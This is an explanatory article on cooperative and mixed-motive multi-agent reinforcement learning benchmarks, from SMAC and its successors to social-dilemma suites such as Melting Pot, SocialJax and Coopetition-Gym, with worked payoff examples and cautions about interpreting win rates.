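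The open-loop policy failed to learn a good strategy on any SMACv2 map. Hiding all the features increased the prediction error by at least 12% of the average value on the SMACv2 maps tested, compared with at most 7% on the original SMAC maps. After 10 million training steps, QMIX and MAPPO won roughly half their battles when the armies were equal in size and very few when their 20 units faced 23.

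Even when scenarios are random, agents may not need to know what their teammates have seen. Ellis and colleagues call partial observability "meaningful" if one agent has information that another needs and cannot work out alone. They added an optional extension to create this situation. The first agent to spot an enemy can always see it, but in the recommended setting the others cannot, even when the enemy is close. The extension also removes the list of available actions, which would otherwise reveal which enemies are in range. QMIX and MAPPO both struggled in this setting, although they came close to solving some of the maps when every agent could see the enemies in its range.

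### Conventions and new partners

Agents may also succeed without observations because they have settled on a convention. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey et al., 2025) showed this with a prediction game. At each step, four agents each choose an action and predict the others' actions, and they share a reward for accurate predictions. An agent normally sees what its two neighbours did on the previous step, but some of the agents in the experiment received no observations, not even the timestep.

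With memory, the blind agents still scored 8.94 and the sighted agents 9.97. Without memory, they scored 9.23 and 9.59. Agents that train together can learn to act predictably, so they don't need to watch each other. When the researchers replaced two of the four agents with scripted ones, all the scores fell to between 4.04 and 4.80. The sighted agents then did no better than the blind ones, so they had apparently not learned to use what they saw.

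Tessera and colleagues then trained new agents alongside scripted partners that repeated a cycle of actions from a random starting point. This time the agents with memory learned to identify the cycle, those without memory did worse, and the blind ones failed. The learning algorithm was the same throughout, so the earlier failure was due to the task, which had never required the agents to take account of one another.

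Agents can do badly with new partners because they end up in unfamiliar situations, as well as because their conventions are incompatible. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) trained ten teams separately in the original Overcooked and then paired cooks from different teams. The average score fell from 163 to 59 in one kitchen but barely changed in the simplest. Each team then trained from situations that mixed pairs had reached, but never with cooks from other teams. In the kitchen where the score had fallen to 59, this raised the mixed pairs' average to 140, so unfamiliar situations caused much of the original drop.

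SMAC's standard test detects neither problem, because it uses only teams whose agents trained together. The agents in the original experiments had even more in common, because Samvelyan and colleagues used the same network for every unit to speed up learning, with the unit's identity as an additional input.

### Whether the agents need memory or each other's information

Some of the criticism of SMAC is too broad. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 scenarios from several cooperative benchmarks, with ten training runs for each method. The methods were MAPPO and its independent version, IPPO, each with and without memory. Twelve of the scenarios came from SMAX, a faster reimplementation of SMAC. Nine of those were based on original SMAC maps and three on SMACv2.

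The first test compared agents with and without memory. A scenario passed if memory significantly improved the return and the agents' actions depended on their history as well as their current observation. The other three tests used mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For example, private information flow from agent i to agent j is

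I(τᵢ, Oᵢ ; Aⱼ | τⱼ, Oⱼ).

Here τ is an agent's past observations and actions, O its current observation, and A its action. The result is positive if i's information helps predict what j will do, even for someone who already knows everything that j has seen and done.

| Test | SMAX, original maps | SMAX, SMACv2 maps | All scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory improves the return | 9 of 9 | 3 of 3 | 16 of 37 |
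| One agent's information helps predict another's action | 6 of 9 | 2 of 3 | 26 of 37 |
| Simultaneous actions are linked beyond what current observations explain | 4 of 9 | 0 of 3 | 24 of 37 |
| One agent's past helps predict another's next action | 6 of 9 | 2 of 3 | 30 of 37 |

Memory helped in fewer than half the scenarios overall, but it helped on all 12 StarCraft maps. This is compatible with the success of open-loop teams on some of the same maps, because an agent with memory can track how much time has passed, which is what it needs to play out a memorised sequence. The benefit of memory therefore does not by itself show that agents use it to work out where hidden enemies are or what teammates have seen.

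The information tests are also easy to pass. The researchers shuffled each agent's actions within an episode to estimate what chance alone would produce. A scenario passed if the real figure exceeded the average of the shuffled ones for any agent under any training method, so failing is stronger evidence than passing. Even a failure applies only to the policies these methods learned, and a better algorithm might use information they ignored.

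Tessera and colleagues suggest that SMACv2 may not have increased the need for private information as intended, because the same share of maps passed that test in both versions. It is hard to be sure with only three SMACv2 maps. The comparison is also slightly unfair to Ellis and colleagues, because the study used maps without the optional extension they designed to increase that need.

### Scores in 2026

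New methods continue to improve results on the original maps, but SMACv2 is still far from solved. *MAGIC* (2026), which introduces a method of the same name, reports average win rates over five training runs. The table shows some of these next to the median win rates that Samvelyan and colleagues reported for QMIX in 2019. All figures are percentages.

| Map | QMIX, 2019 | QMIX, 2026 | MAPPO, 2026 | MAGIC, 2026 |
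|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots on each side | 97 | 92.4 | 94.1 | 97.8 |
| 5 marines against 6 | 70 | 78.5 | 90.5 | 95.6 |
| MMM2 (10 mixed units against 12) | 69 | 74.2 | 81.4 | 87.3 |
| 6 Hydralisks against 8 Zealots | 3 | 58.6 | 71.2 | 85.2 |
| Corridor | 1 | 48.2 | 54.8 | 83.4 |
| SMACv2, 5 Protoss units on each side | – | 36.8 | 47.5 | 66.5 |

All three methods had their lowest scores on SMACv2. The highest attainable win rate there may be below 100%, since a random start can leave a team in a very bad position. *MASTARS* (2026) also reports that QMIX teams did not come close to winning every battle on SMACv2. *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026) describes a method that did well on SMAC but not on SMACv2. However, the method's SMACv2 runs were far shorter than the QMIX and MAPPO runs reported alongside them, so the harder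 maps may account for only part of the drop.

Comparing scores from different papers is risky. On corridor, the score is 1% in one QMIX column and 48.2% in the other, although the basic algorithm is the same. Tuning, implementation details and the length of training can all produce such differences. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a method may look strong because of a particular map, number of agents, reward shaping or random seed.

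Differences between training runs can also be larger than differences between methods. *GRASP* (2026) reports an average win rate of 78.3% for its own method and 61.9% for MAPPO when three Stalkers and five Zealots face three Stalkers and six Zealots. Each average comes from only three runs, and the standard deviations are 36.0 and 34.5 points. Win rates of 99%, 99% and 37% would produce almost exactly the average and standard deviation reported for *GRASP*'s method. The gap of 16 points between the methods has a standard error of about 29 points, so these results cannot show which is better on this map. On MMM2, *GRASP*'s method averaged 96.7% with a standard deviation of 3.1 points, which is much better evidence that it wins reliably.

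### How to read a high win rate

Suppose a paper reports a win rate above 90% on a SMAC map, with several training runs and little variation between them. This supports the following conclusions:

- The method reliably finds a joint policy that beats the built-in enemy on that map within the stated amount of training.
- The agents can carry out the policy separately, each using only its own observations, with no central controller.
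- If the map is one of the four on which open-loop policies failed, or comes from SMACv2, the agents are probably reacting to what they see. On the easy maps, the score alone does not justify that conclusion.
- The method is better than a rival if both had the same training budget and equally careful tuning, and the gap is large compared with the variation between runs.

The same win rate cannot support these conclusions, although all of them concern cooperation:

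- The agents would work well with teammates from another training run, or with people.
- The agents have learned to work out what their teammates know. A convention or a fixed sequence may be enough.
- Every agent contributes. A large team can win with a lazy member, and the win rate does not identify it.
- The method would do well on other tasks with a shared reward, especially if rewards are rare or an agent's best action depends on what its teammates do at the same moment.

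## Why stronger opponents do not add mixed motives

SMAC tests every team against the same built-in scripted opponent, and the most common fix is to change that opponent. Newer benchmarks use a random mixture of scripts, a second learning team, or an opponent that agents can beat only with a plan. A high score on these benchmarks is better evidence that a team can fight, but the team's members still have identical interests.

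### Mixed scripts in SMAC-HARD

*SMAC-Hard* (Deng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a flaw in the script that controls SMAC's enemy units. The script orders every unit to advance to the learning team's starting point and attack any agents it sees. Units that see no agents get stuck at that point, so a team can hide at first and then destroy them one at a time. Many trained teams do this when their three Stalkers and five Zealots face three Stalkers and six Zealots. Memorised sequences of actions fail on that map, so the winning teams probably react to what they see, but some have mainly learned to exploit the script's flaw.

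Deng and colleagues then trained QMIX and MAPPO with 10 marines against 11, using two simple enemy scripts, one that always attacked the nearest marine and one that always attacked the weakest. Within two million training steps, both methods won all or nearly all their battles against either script alone. When the enemy chose between the scripts at random, QMIX won 36.88% of battles and MAPPO 39.38%. A wounded marine should fall back from an enemy that attacks the nearest target, but step forward to draw the fire of one that attacks the weakest. Against the mixture, the team first has to work out which enemy it is facing.

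The resulting benchmark, SMAC-HARD, lets researchers edit the enemy's scripts and set the probability that each is used. Language models planned and wrote the supplied scripts, then revised them after simulated battles. SMAC-HARD also supports self-play, in which the enemy army learns too, but the published experiments test QMIX, MAPPO, QPLEX, LDSA and HAPPO only against scripted enemies.

In a "black-box" test, teams trained for ten million steps against SMAC's original script and then fought the mixed scripts without further training. The table gives QMIX's win rates as percentages.

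| Map | Original script, 2 million steps | Mixed scripts, 2 million steps | Mixed scripts, 10 million steps | Black-box test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots on each side | 97 | 34 | 41 | 5 |
| 10 marines against 11 | 95 | 36 | 68 | 0 |
| MMM (10 mixed units on each side) | 98 | 82 | 99 | 0 |
| 3 Stalkers against 3 Zealots | 99 | 88 | 99 | 34 |
| 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots | 78 | 21 | 34 | 53 |
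| 2 marines against 1 Zealot | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two columns use the same amount of training, so the drop between them comes from the change of enemy. The black-box results are worse, and none of the four methods in that test won a battle on 12 of the 23 maps.

Some of those zeros are better evidence of poor transfer than others. On MMM, QMIX can beat the mixed scripts almost every time if it trains against them, so its score of zero in the black-box test is a clear failure to transfer. On the map with two marines against a Zealot, no method beat the mixed scripts, even after ten million training steps against them. SMAC's original Zealot switches its attack to whichever marine is attacking, so the marines can distract it by taking turns. SMAC-HARD's Zealot keeps chasing one marine, which has to stay out of reach while the other shoots. The zero on that map may only show that the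 new task is very hard.

With three Stalkers against five Zealots, QMIX did better in the black-box test than after training against the mixed scripts. Deng and colleagues point out that the Stalkers have to learn kiting to win this battle, and kiting also works against other scripts. Against three Zealots, a cruder attack can beat the original script, but it transfers less well. MAPPO, however, won 94% of battles against five Zealots after training against the mixed scripts and 54% in the black-box test, so the benefit of varied training seems to depend on the method as well as the map.

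Choosing the opponent's script at random makes the environment harder to predict, because the script for the current battle becomes a hidden part of the state. The learning agents still all receive the same reward, so the proof that no two of them can rank outcomes differently still holds. Deng and colleagues describe the task as a Dec-POMDP with one shared reward.

### Enemies that learn

*StarCraft+* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lets learning algorithms control both armies in StarCraft II battles. In its paired mode, two teams keep learning from battles against each other. In its mixed mode, only one team learns, and its enemy in each battle comes at random from a pool of eight trained teams and the built-in AI.

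Li and colleagues compared eight algorithms, including QMIX and VDN. In the paired mode, win rates rose and fell as each side adapted, and no algorithm came first on every map. It is hard to measure progress with these win rates because each win for one team is a loss for another, so the average over all pairings cannot exceed 50%, however much both sides improve.

Each algorithm also controlled five marines against six controlled by COMA, the weakest algorithm in equal battles. None could beat COMA, although QMIX wins more than 70% of battles against SMAC's script on the same map. Much of QMIX's success against the script probably comes from the script's poor play.

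Training against learning enemies made teams more robust. In battles between teams from different modes, those from the paired and mixed modes won more often than those trained only against the built-in AI. The evidence from the paired mode is stronger, because teams from the mixed mode may have met very similar opponents in training.

Rafieioskouei, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report a stronger result on unfamiliar opponents in *SLICR*. They added trained enemy teams to SMAC-HARD and kept some enemies out of training. Their agents, which learn to infer the enemy's strategy from their own observations, won about 90% of battles against the unfamiliar enemies with three Stalkers against three Zealots. LIAM, an earlier method that also models opponents, rarely won. However, a version of SLICR that did not try to identify the enemy's strategy did just as well on this map, with a median win rate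 of 87% compared with 86% for the full version. The advantage over LIAM may therefore come from SLICR's reward, which it calculates from a logical description of the goal. All the allied units receive the same reward.

### Strategy in place of unit control

*HLSMAC* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, AAMAS, 2026) argues that SMAC and similar benchmarks emphasise micromanagement, the fine control of individual units, over strategy. It introduces 12 scenarios based on the *Thirty-Six Stratagems*, a classical Chinese collection. The maps are larger than SMAC's, units have more abilities, and a team can often win without killing every enemy.

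In one scenario, 14 enemy units are attacking the allied base, and the team's seven Zealots are too far away to save it. If the Zealots approach the enemy base, the attackers rush back. The faster units arrive first, so the Zealots can defeat the attackers in successive waves.

Hong and colleagues tested 21 algorithms on HLSMAC, and nearly 80% of the combinations of algorithm and scenario produced no wins. A win does not always show strategic understanding. RIIT won 93% of battles in one scenario without following the intended stratagem. In the scenario with the two bases, the retreat is a scripted trigger, so agents can learn by trial and error that going to a certain place makes the attackers leave, without understanding what the enemy is trying to protect. HLSMAC may be a better test of planning than SMAC, but Hong and colleagues still present it as a cooperative benchmark.

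### A contest between teams

SMAC-HARD and HLSMAC make the environment more varied. The battle arena adds a second learning team whose interests oppose the first's, without giving the two teams anything to gain by cooperating, as a mixed-motive setting would.

Suppose Red and Blue are teams of marines, and every marine receives 1 if its team wins and −1 if it loses. Red chooses whether its wounded marine falls back or steps forward, and Blue chooses whether to attack the nearest marine or the weakest. Red wins 90% of battles with the right response and 30% with the wrong one. Each cell lists the expected reward of every Red marine, then that of every Blue marine.

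| | Blue attacks the nearest | Blue attacks the weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Red's wounded marine falls back | 0.8, −0.8 | −0.4, 0.4 |
| Red's wounded marine steps forward | −0.4, 0.4 | 0.8, −0.8 |

The teams' payoffs in each cell add up to zero, so any change that helps Red hurts Blue by the same amount, and neither team has a reason to make a truce or return a favour. Within Red, all the marines receive the same reward in every cell, so their interests never conflict.

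The contest can still require a lot of skill. If Blue chooses its plan at random, a Red team that cannot tell which plan it is facing wins 60% of battles on average, whatever it does, while one that can tell wins 90%. This is a useful test of whether Red can recognise its opponent's plan, but it provides no evidence about reciprocity or free riding.

The battle arena is not perfectly zero-sum, because both teams receive a penalty if time runs out. If the penalty is 0.5, both teams prefer an even battle, which is worth 0 to each on average, to running out of time. This gives them a small common interest, but it disappears if one team expects to win less than a quarter of the time. The penalty also doesn't create conflicting interests within either team.

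The word "mixed" can cause confusion. *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game* (2022) calls a battle between two teams "mixed cooperative-competitive", although teammates share one reward. Agents in such a game cooperate with teammates and compete with enemies, but no two agents have interests that partly agree and partly conflict. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) avoids this confusion by treating two-team zero-sum games separately from general-sum games such as social dilemmas.

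### Rewards that divide a team

To create mixed motives inside a team, a designer has to change how its members are rewarded relative to one another. The strength of the enemy is a separate choice. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes play against each other. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a system that handles rewards within a team separately from competition between teams. It combines each hero's own reward with the team's average, and the weight on that average is called "team spirit". At 0 each hero keeps its own reward, and at 1 the team splits all rewards equally. The system then subtracts the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward.

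Changing the team spirit redistributes rewards within a team without changing the team's total, so the rewards of all ten heroes add up to zero at any setting. When team spirit is below 1, two teammates may both gain from winning and still compete for the reward for a kill. A game that is zero-sum overall can therefore contain mixed motives within each team. The designers introduced team spirit to help with credit assignment, and wanted heroes to serve the whole team in the end.

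Penalizing each agent for its own injury or death can turn an ordinary SMAC battle into a social dilemma. Suppose marines A and B face a scripted enemy. They win 90% of battles if both advance, 50% if only one does, and 10% if neither does. Each marine receives 10 for a win, and a marine that advances loses an average of 5 in penalties.

| | B advances | B hangs back |
|---|---|---|
| A advances | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
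| A hangs back | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each marine does better by hanging back, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if neither advances than if both do. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though the opponent's script is unchanged. Splitting all penalties equally between the marines would remove the dilemma.

Unequal rewards alone do not give teammates conflicting interests. *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities* (2025) considers teams in which a member's gain from changing its behaviour is always a fixed positive multiple of the team's gain. Such a team still acts like a single player against its adversary.

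*Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) changes the rewards in MMM2, the SMAC map where ten mixed units fight 12 enemies. In the modified version, Selfish-MMM2, each unit earns points only for damage it deals itself and loses points if it dies. Units benefit when their teammates kill dangerous enemies, but they also compete to deal the damage. The Medivac heals other units and cannot attack, so it can never earn a positive reward. Its only selfish reason to heal its teammates is that they may help keep it alive.

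The enemy in Selfish-MMM2 is still SMAC's built-in AI. Li and colleagues' method, which adjusts training to serve both individual and collective goals, won 92.64% of battles, 23.61 percentage points more than the next best method. The win rate shows that the units achieved their common goal, but not how they divided the damage, since a team could win just as often by leaving a few units to take most of it. To detect free riding, an evaluator would also need each unit's own return.

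## Choosing mixed-motive environments

Selfish-MMM2 adds a conflict of interest to a map that had none. Other environments include a conflict by design, and an evaluator can choose among them by the kind of conflict, which matters because a remedy for one kind may do little for another. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, penalized agents for unequal rewards in two games. In Cleanup, where some agent must do work that earns it no reward, cooperation rose when agents were penalized for earning more than others, but not when they were penalized for earning less. In Harvest, where every agent must limit how much it takes, the penalty for earning more helped only slightly. The penalty for earning less helped much more, even when only one agent in five had it, because that agent punished the others for taking too much.

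### Six kinds of conflict

The table gives one environment for each of six conflicts, drawn from three suites: Melting Pot, Pant and Yu's Coopetition-Gym, and SocialJax. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds nine social dilemmas, most of them from Melting Pot, to run quickly on GPUs.

| Conflict | Environment | Suite | What tempts an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providing a public good | Clean Up | Melting Pot, SocialJax | Harvesting while others clean the river |
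| Sparing a shared resource | Commons Harvest | Melting Pot, SocialJax | Taking the last apples before somebody else does |
| Risky coordination | Stag Hunt in the Matrix | Melting Pot | Settling for a smaller, safe reward |
| Disagreement over a convention | Bach or Stravinsky in the Matrix | Melting Pot | Holding out for its own favourite |
| Trust | Gift Refinement | Melting Pot, SocialJax | Keeping a gift and returning nothing |
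| Reciprocity | ReciprocalDilemma | Coopetition-Gym | Contributing little while its partner contributes |

In Melting Pot's "in the Matrix" worlds, agents walk around collecting tokens, each of which stands for a move in a classic two-player game. When one agent fires a beam at another, both receive a payoff. The share of each token in an agent's inventory sets the weight on each move. Guo and colleagues' version of the Prisoner's Dilemma pays 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and −1 when only one player defects. Suppose A has three "cooperate" tokens and one "defect" token, while B has one of each. A's payoff is

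0.75 × 0.5 × 3 + 0.75 × 0.5 × (−1) + 0.25 × 0.5 × 5 + 0.25 × 0.5 × 1 = 1.5,

and the same calculation for B gives 3. Agents cannot see each other's inventories, so each has to watch what the other is picking up.

In the Stag Hunt version, hunting a stag gives the highest reward, but only if the other player hunts it too. Both players agree on the best outcome, but the risk of hunting alone can deter them from pursuing it. In Bach or Stravinsky, both players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one.

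Allelopathic Harvest has the same disagreement on a larger scale. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets et al., 2022) describes its rules. Sixteen players share 348 berry plants, initially divided equally between three colours. Eight players get 2 for a red berry and 1 for any other, and the other eight get 2 for a green one. At each step, an unripe berry ripens with probability 0.000005 times the number of plants of its colour. If the players always eat berries as soon as they ripen, the starting mixture yields about 0.2 berries per step, and a field of a single colour yields about 0.6. If they also share the berries equally, turning the whole field red gives the players who prefer red 4.5 times their original reward and those who prefer green 2.25 times theirs. Both groups gain from agreeing on either colour, but each has a reason to hold out for its own.

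Gift Refinement tests trust. An agent can consume a token for a reward of 1 or give it to another agent, which turns it into three tokens. Each of those can triple once more if it is given away. If A gives B a token and B returns all three, A ends up with nine, but B can instead consume the three and leave A with nothing.

TrustDilemma, an environment in Coopetition-Gym, keeps a score between 0 and 1 for each agent's trust in its partner. A strongly cooperative action by the partner raises the score by 10% of its distance from 1, and a strong defection lowers the score by 30%. One strong defection therefore lowers a score of 0.8 to 0.56, and the partner needs eight strongly cooperative steps to restore it. The environment thus calculates how much trust the partner has earned, which an agent in Gift Refinement has to judge for itself.

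ReciprocalDilemma does something similar for reciprocity. Two agents each choose how much to contribute at every one of 100 steps. Under the suite's usual reward setting, an agent receives a bonus when its partner contributes more than the partner's recent average, and a penalty when the partner contributes less. The bonus does not depend on what the agent does at that step, so a high return does not prove reciprocity. To test for reciprocity, an evaluator has to vary the partner's contributions and check whether the agent's contributions follow.

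Leibo and colleagues published a chart of such concepts for the original Melting Pot worlds, but warned that it was only a rough guide. Most worlds involve several concepts. Clean Up, for example, involves reciprocity and the division of labour as well as free riding.

### Clean Up

Clean Up has seven agents, an orchard and a river. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it picks and nothing for any other work. Waste builds up in the river at a steady rate and slows the growth of apples. In Guo and colleagues' version, the probability that an apple grows back at a given step is

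P = α · min(max((θ_d − d) / (θ_d − θ_r), 0), 1).

Here d is the polluted share of the river, θ_d is the share at which growth stops, θ_r is the share at or below which growth is fastest, and α is the highest possible probability. If θ_d were 0.4 and θ_r were 0, apples would grow at a quarter of their full rate when 30% of the river was polluted and would stop growing at 40%.

Any agent can remove waste, but only from a short distance, so it has to leave the orchard and miss apples while it cleans. The agents who stay in the orchard get most of the benefit. Agents can also fire a beam that removes another agent from the game for 50 steps, so a group can punish members who never clean.

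In Hughes and colleagues' original game, the river starts with slightly more waste than the level at which apples stop growing, so nobody gets any apples unless someone cleans. Guo and colleagues' agents reached this outcome when each trained on its own reward. They cleaned about nine tiles of river and had a mean return of 0. Agents that trained on a shared reward cleaned about 110 tiles and had a mean return of 970.

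In a successful group, at least one agent is always cleaning the river. According to Agapiou and colleagues, apples grow best when two agents clean at the same time. The agents may take turns, or two of them may clean throughout the episode while the other five eat. Both arrangements can produce a high total return, but permanent cleaners receive almost no reward, so an evaluator again needs each agent's own return.

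In Clean Up, free riders get apples only if enough other agents are cleaning. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, apples grew only when at least three agents cooperated. An agent that starts cleaning when too few others do may therefore get no reward for it, which makes cooperation hard to discover by trial and error.

### Commons Harvest

In Commons Harvest, apples can regrow without any work from the agents, provided the agents leave some unpicked. Each apple is again worth 1 to the agent that picks it. The probability that an apple regrows in an empty spot depends on how many apples remain within two cells. In Guo and colleagues' version, this probability is 0.025 per step with three or more apples nearby, 0.005 with two, 0.001 with one and 0 with none. Once agents have emptied a patch, it therefore stays empty for the rest of the episode.

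Suppose a patch has four spots, all within two cells of one another, and an agent has it to itself for 1,000 steps. It picks some apples immediately, then each new one as soon as it appears.

| Apples the agent always leaves | Expected regrowth per step | Expected harvest |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 × 0.025 | 26 |
| 2 | 2 × 0.005 | 12 |
| 1 | 3 × 0.001 | 6 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 |

A lone agent does best by leaving three apples. If a second agent arrives, those apples are the easiest reward on the map, and the second agent can take them at any moment. Leaving them then benefits the first agent only if the second also holds back.

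A failed group picks apples quickly at first and then wanders around a map with no apples. In the open version of the game, Guo and colleagues' agents that trained on their own rewards had a mean return of 67 and left about one apple on the map. Those that trained on a shared reward had a mean return of 420 and left about 24. Agents can also pick too few apples, so a full map doesn't by itself show that a group has succeeded. Agents trained to favour the others' gains left about 38 apples, but their return was only 255 because they left good apples uneaten.

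The map's layout changes which solutions are available. In Commons Harvest: Open, a single greedy agent can ruin apple patches all over the map. The Closed version puts the apples in two rooms with one entrance each, so one agent can guard a room and keep the others out. In the Partnership version, each room has two entrances, so guarding it takes two agents that can rely on each other. The open map is the better test of restraint, because a group on the closed map may succeed by privatizing the apples instead.

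### From two players to a group

Cleanup and Harvest come from research on sequential social dilemmas. The 2017 paper that introduced the term used two two-player games, Gathering and Wolfpack. Pant and Yu describe Gathering as a Prisoner's Dilemma extended over time and Wolfpack as an extended Stag Hunt. Guo and colleagues report that, in the same year, Pérolat and colleagues turned a commons problem from laboratory research into an environment for learning agents. Hughes and colleagues then studied Cleanup and Harvest with five agents in each game and extended the definition of a sequential social dilemma to larger groups. Melting Pot later included both games.

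Hughes and colleagues used a Schelling diagram to describe a five-player game, because a table with four cells can only describe two players. Its two lines show one player's payoffs from cooperating and from defecting, depending on ℓ, the number of other players who cooperate. The conditions for a social dilemma are much the same as for two players. Fear now means that the defection line is above the cooperation line when few others cooperate, and greed means that it is above when many do.

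As in the two-player version, researchers first need cooperative and defecting policies, which they can't derive from the rules of a game like Cleanup. Hughes and colleagues obtained these policies by changing the environment. In Harvest, they stopped some agents from picking apples where few were left, and in Cleanup, they took away some agents' ability to clean. Guo and colleagues took their cooperators from groups trained on a shared reward and their defectors from groups trained on individual rewards.

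Guo and colleagues' diagrams show greed in Clean Up but fear in Commons Harvest, where an agent did better by cooperating if all the others cooperated. The Commons Harvest result depends on the policies they compared. Their defectors had learned to strip patches bare, which hurts everyone, including the defector. A defector that took more than its share but left enough apples for regrowth might still gain.

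The diagrams are nonetheless a better guide than a game's name. In Coop Mining, another Melting Pot world, an agent gets a reward of 1 for mining iron alone, while two to four agents who mine gold together get 8 each. Guo and colleagues list it as a kind of Stag Hunt, where the only reason to defect should be fear. But their diagram shows that the main reason is greed, because agents that cooperate on gold leave more iron for a defector.

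Changing the number of players can also change the conflict. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) uses Coop Mining with two players and treats it as a cooperative task. Under Guo and colleagues' rules, two players get no gold unless both join in, so neither gains much by leaving the work to the other. A good result with two players would be weak evidence about free riding in a group of six.

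### Comparing the suites

| | Melting Pot 2.0 | SocialJax | Coopetition-Gym v1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | More than 50 | 9 | 20 |
| Agents | 2 to 16 | 2 to 7 | 2 to 6 |
| Actions | Moving, turning and special actions such as firing a beam | Similar actions on a simpler grid | One number, the level of cooperation |
| Observations | Colour image of 88 × 88 pixels | 11 × 11 grid of object codes | List of numbers |
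| Equilibria | Generally unknown | Generally unknown, but Schelling diagrams available | Formulas for some environments, numerical solutions for others |
| Computing cost | 150 to 1,300 hours for a billion steps of Coins (estimate) | Less than 3 hours for a billion steps of Coins | About $10,500 for the full reference study |

Melting Pot covers the widest range of situations, but it includes purely cooperative and purely competitive worlds, so an evaluator still has to check each one for a conflict of interest. Its other advantage is that it has more than 250 test scenarios with unfamiliar co-players, whereas the returns that Guo and colleagues report for SocialJax come from agents that trained together.

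SocialJax's advantage is speed, which it gains by running thousands of games at once. A single copy of Clean Up is slower in SocialJax, at 1,100 steps per second against 2,700 for the original, but 4,096 copies together reach 610,000. A laboratory without a suitable graphics processor would see little of this benefit. Guo and colleagues compared the programs on one graphics processor with 14 CPU cores. They extrapolated Melting Pot's time for a billion steps from its measured speed, and the range in the table reflects two different training libraries.

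SocialJax agents see a grid of codes instead of an image, so they don't have to learn to recognise objects. This matters less than it might seem, because all the academic participants in the 2023 Melting Pot contest shrank each 8 × 8-pixel cell to a single pixel, which also left an 11 × 11 grid.

Coopetition-Gym, released in May 2026, takes its name from "coopetition", a business term for cooperating with a competitor. Pant and Yu divide its environments into four classes of five:

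- **Interdependence:** each agent's gains depend on the others in a fixed way. In PartnerHoldUp, a supplier depends heavily on a stronger partner that can squeeze it.
- **Trust:** past behaviour affects later payoffs. RecoveryRace begins after a breach, and two agents have 150 steps to rebuild trust to 90% of its maximum.
- **Collective action:** a group produces something together. In CoalitionFormation, the group expels members whose contributions fall below a threshold.
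- **Reciprocity:** agents respond to each other's recent behaviour. In GraduatedSanction, six agents share a resource and punishments grow with repeated defection.

The reference study covered 16 learning algorithms, 20 environments, three reward settings and seven random seeds. The 6,720 combinations cost about $1.50 each on average, although the slowest algorithm took about 92 hours for a single run of one environment. A researcher testing one new algorithm would need only a small part of this budget.

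Pant and Yu also compare suites on four features, and only theirs has all four. They chose the features themselves and left SocialJax out of the comparison, although it also lets researchers switch between individual and shared rewards. The features may still be useful, but researchers still need to ask which conflict their evaluation needs.

### Solvable games and richer worlds

The main attraction of Coopetition-Gym is that an evaluator can work out what selfish and cooperative play are worth before training anything. In the collective-action class, each of n agents chooses a contribution aᵢ between 0 and 50. Leaving aside a bonus for loyalty, the payoff is

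πᵢ = (25 / n) · S^0.7 − aᵢ,

where S is the total contribution. A selfish agent raises its contribution until one more unit adds exactly 1 to its own share:

(25 × 0.7 / n) · S^(−0.3) = 1.

With four agents, the total contribution S at the selfish equilibrium is about 137. If the agents contribute equally, each puts in about 34 and earns about 161. Under full cooperation, each puts in the maximum of 50 and earns about 205. An evaluator can compare a learned policy with both outcomes.

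Pant and Yu give this equilibrium as 3.53 per agent, which is wrong because an agent at that level would gain almost 2 and give up 1 by contributing one more unit. Their formula yields 137, which is the total for the whole group. Anyone who uses the equilibrium as a baseline should recalculate it from the payoff function. The mistake is easy to find because the game is solvable. Clean Up has no comparable figure to check because its equilibria are unknown.

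The suite's trust and reciprocity classes are more complex. Their payoffs depend on what happened earlier, so Pant and Yu have to compute reference policies numerically.

A solvable game leaves out much of what makes cooperation difficult. In Coopetition-Gym, an agent's only action is to choose a number that sets how much it cooperates. In Clean Up, an agent has to discover that removing waste from a river makes apples grow somewhere else, and that other agents may eat them. A group that fails in Clean Up may be selfish, or it may never have learned what cleaning does. Failure in Coopetition-Gym is less likely to come from misunderstanding the situation, but success there does not show that the agents could recognise a chance to cooperate if it were not given to them as an explicit action.

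Pant and Yu accept that their games are more stylised, but argue that this is necessary to isolate one mechanism at a time. They also acknowledge that the current version cannot represent openly competitive acts such as sabotage or price undercutting. Their suite is better for finding out why a method produces cooperation, while Melting Pot and SocialJax are better for testing whether it still does so when agents have to learn how the environment works.

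### The four business case studies

Pant and Yu calibrated four of their environments to real business relationships. Experts rated how much each party depended on the other for things such as supplies and intellectual property, and a weighted average of these ratings gave a coefficient between 0 and 1. For the joint venture in which Samsung and Sony made LCD panels, the coefficient is 0.86 for Sony's dependence on Samsung and 0.64 for Samsung's on Sony. Under the suite's usual reward setting, an action that made Samsung lose 10 would be worthwhile for Sony only if Sony gained more than 8.6. In the reverse case, Samsung would need to gain more than 6.4.

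Two analysts then compared the simulated relationship with the historical record, item by item.

| Case | Items matched | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung and Sony's LCD joint venture | 59 of 60 | 98.3% |
| Apple's iOS App Store | 48 of 55 | 87.3% |
| Apache HTTP Server, an open-source project | 52 of 60 | 86.7% |
| The Renault–Nissan alliance | 49 of 60 | 81.7% |

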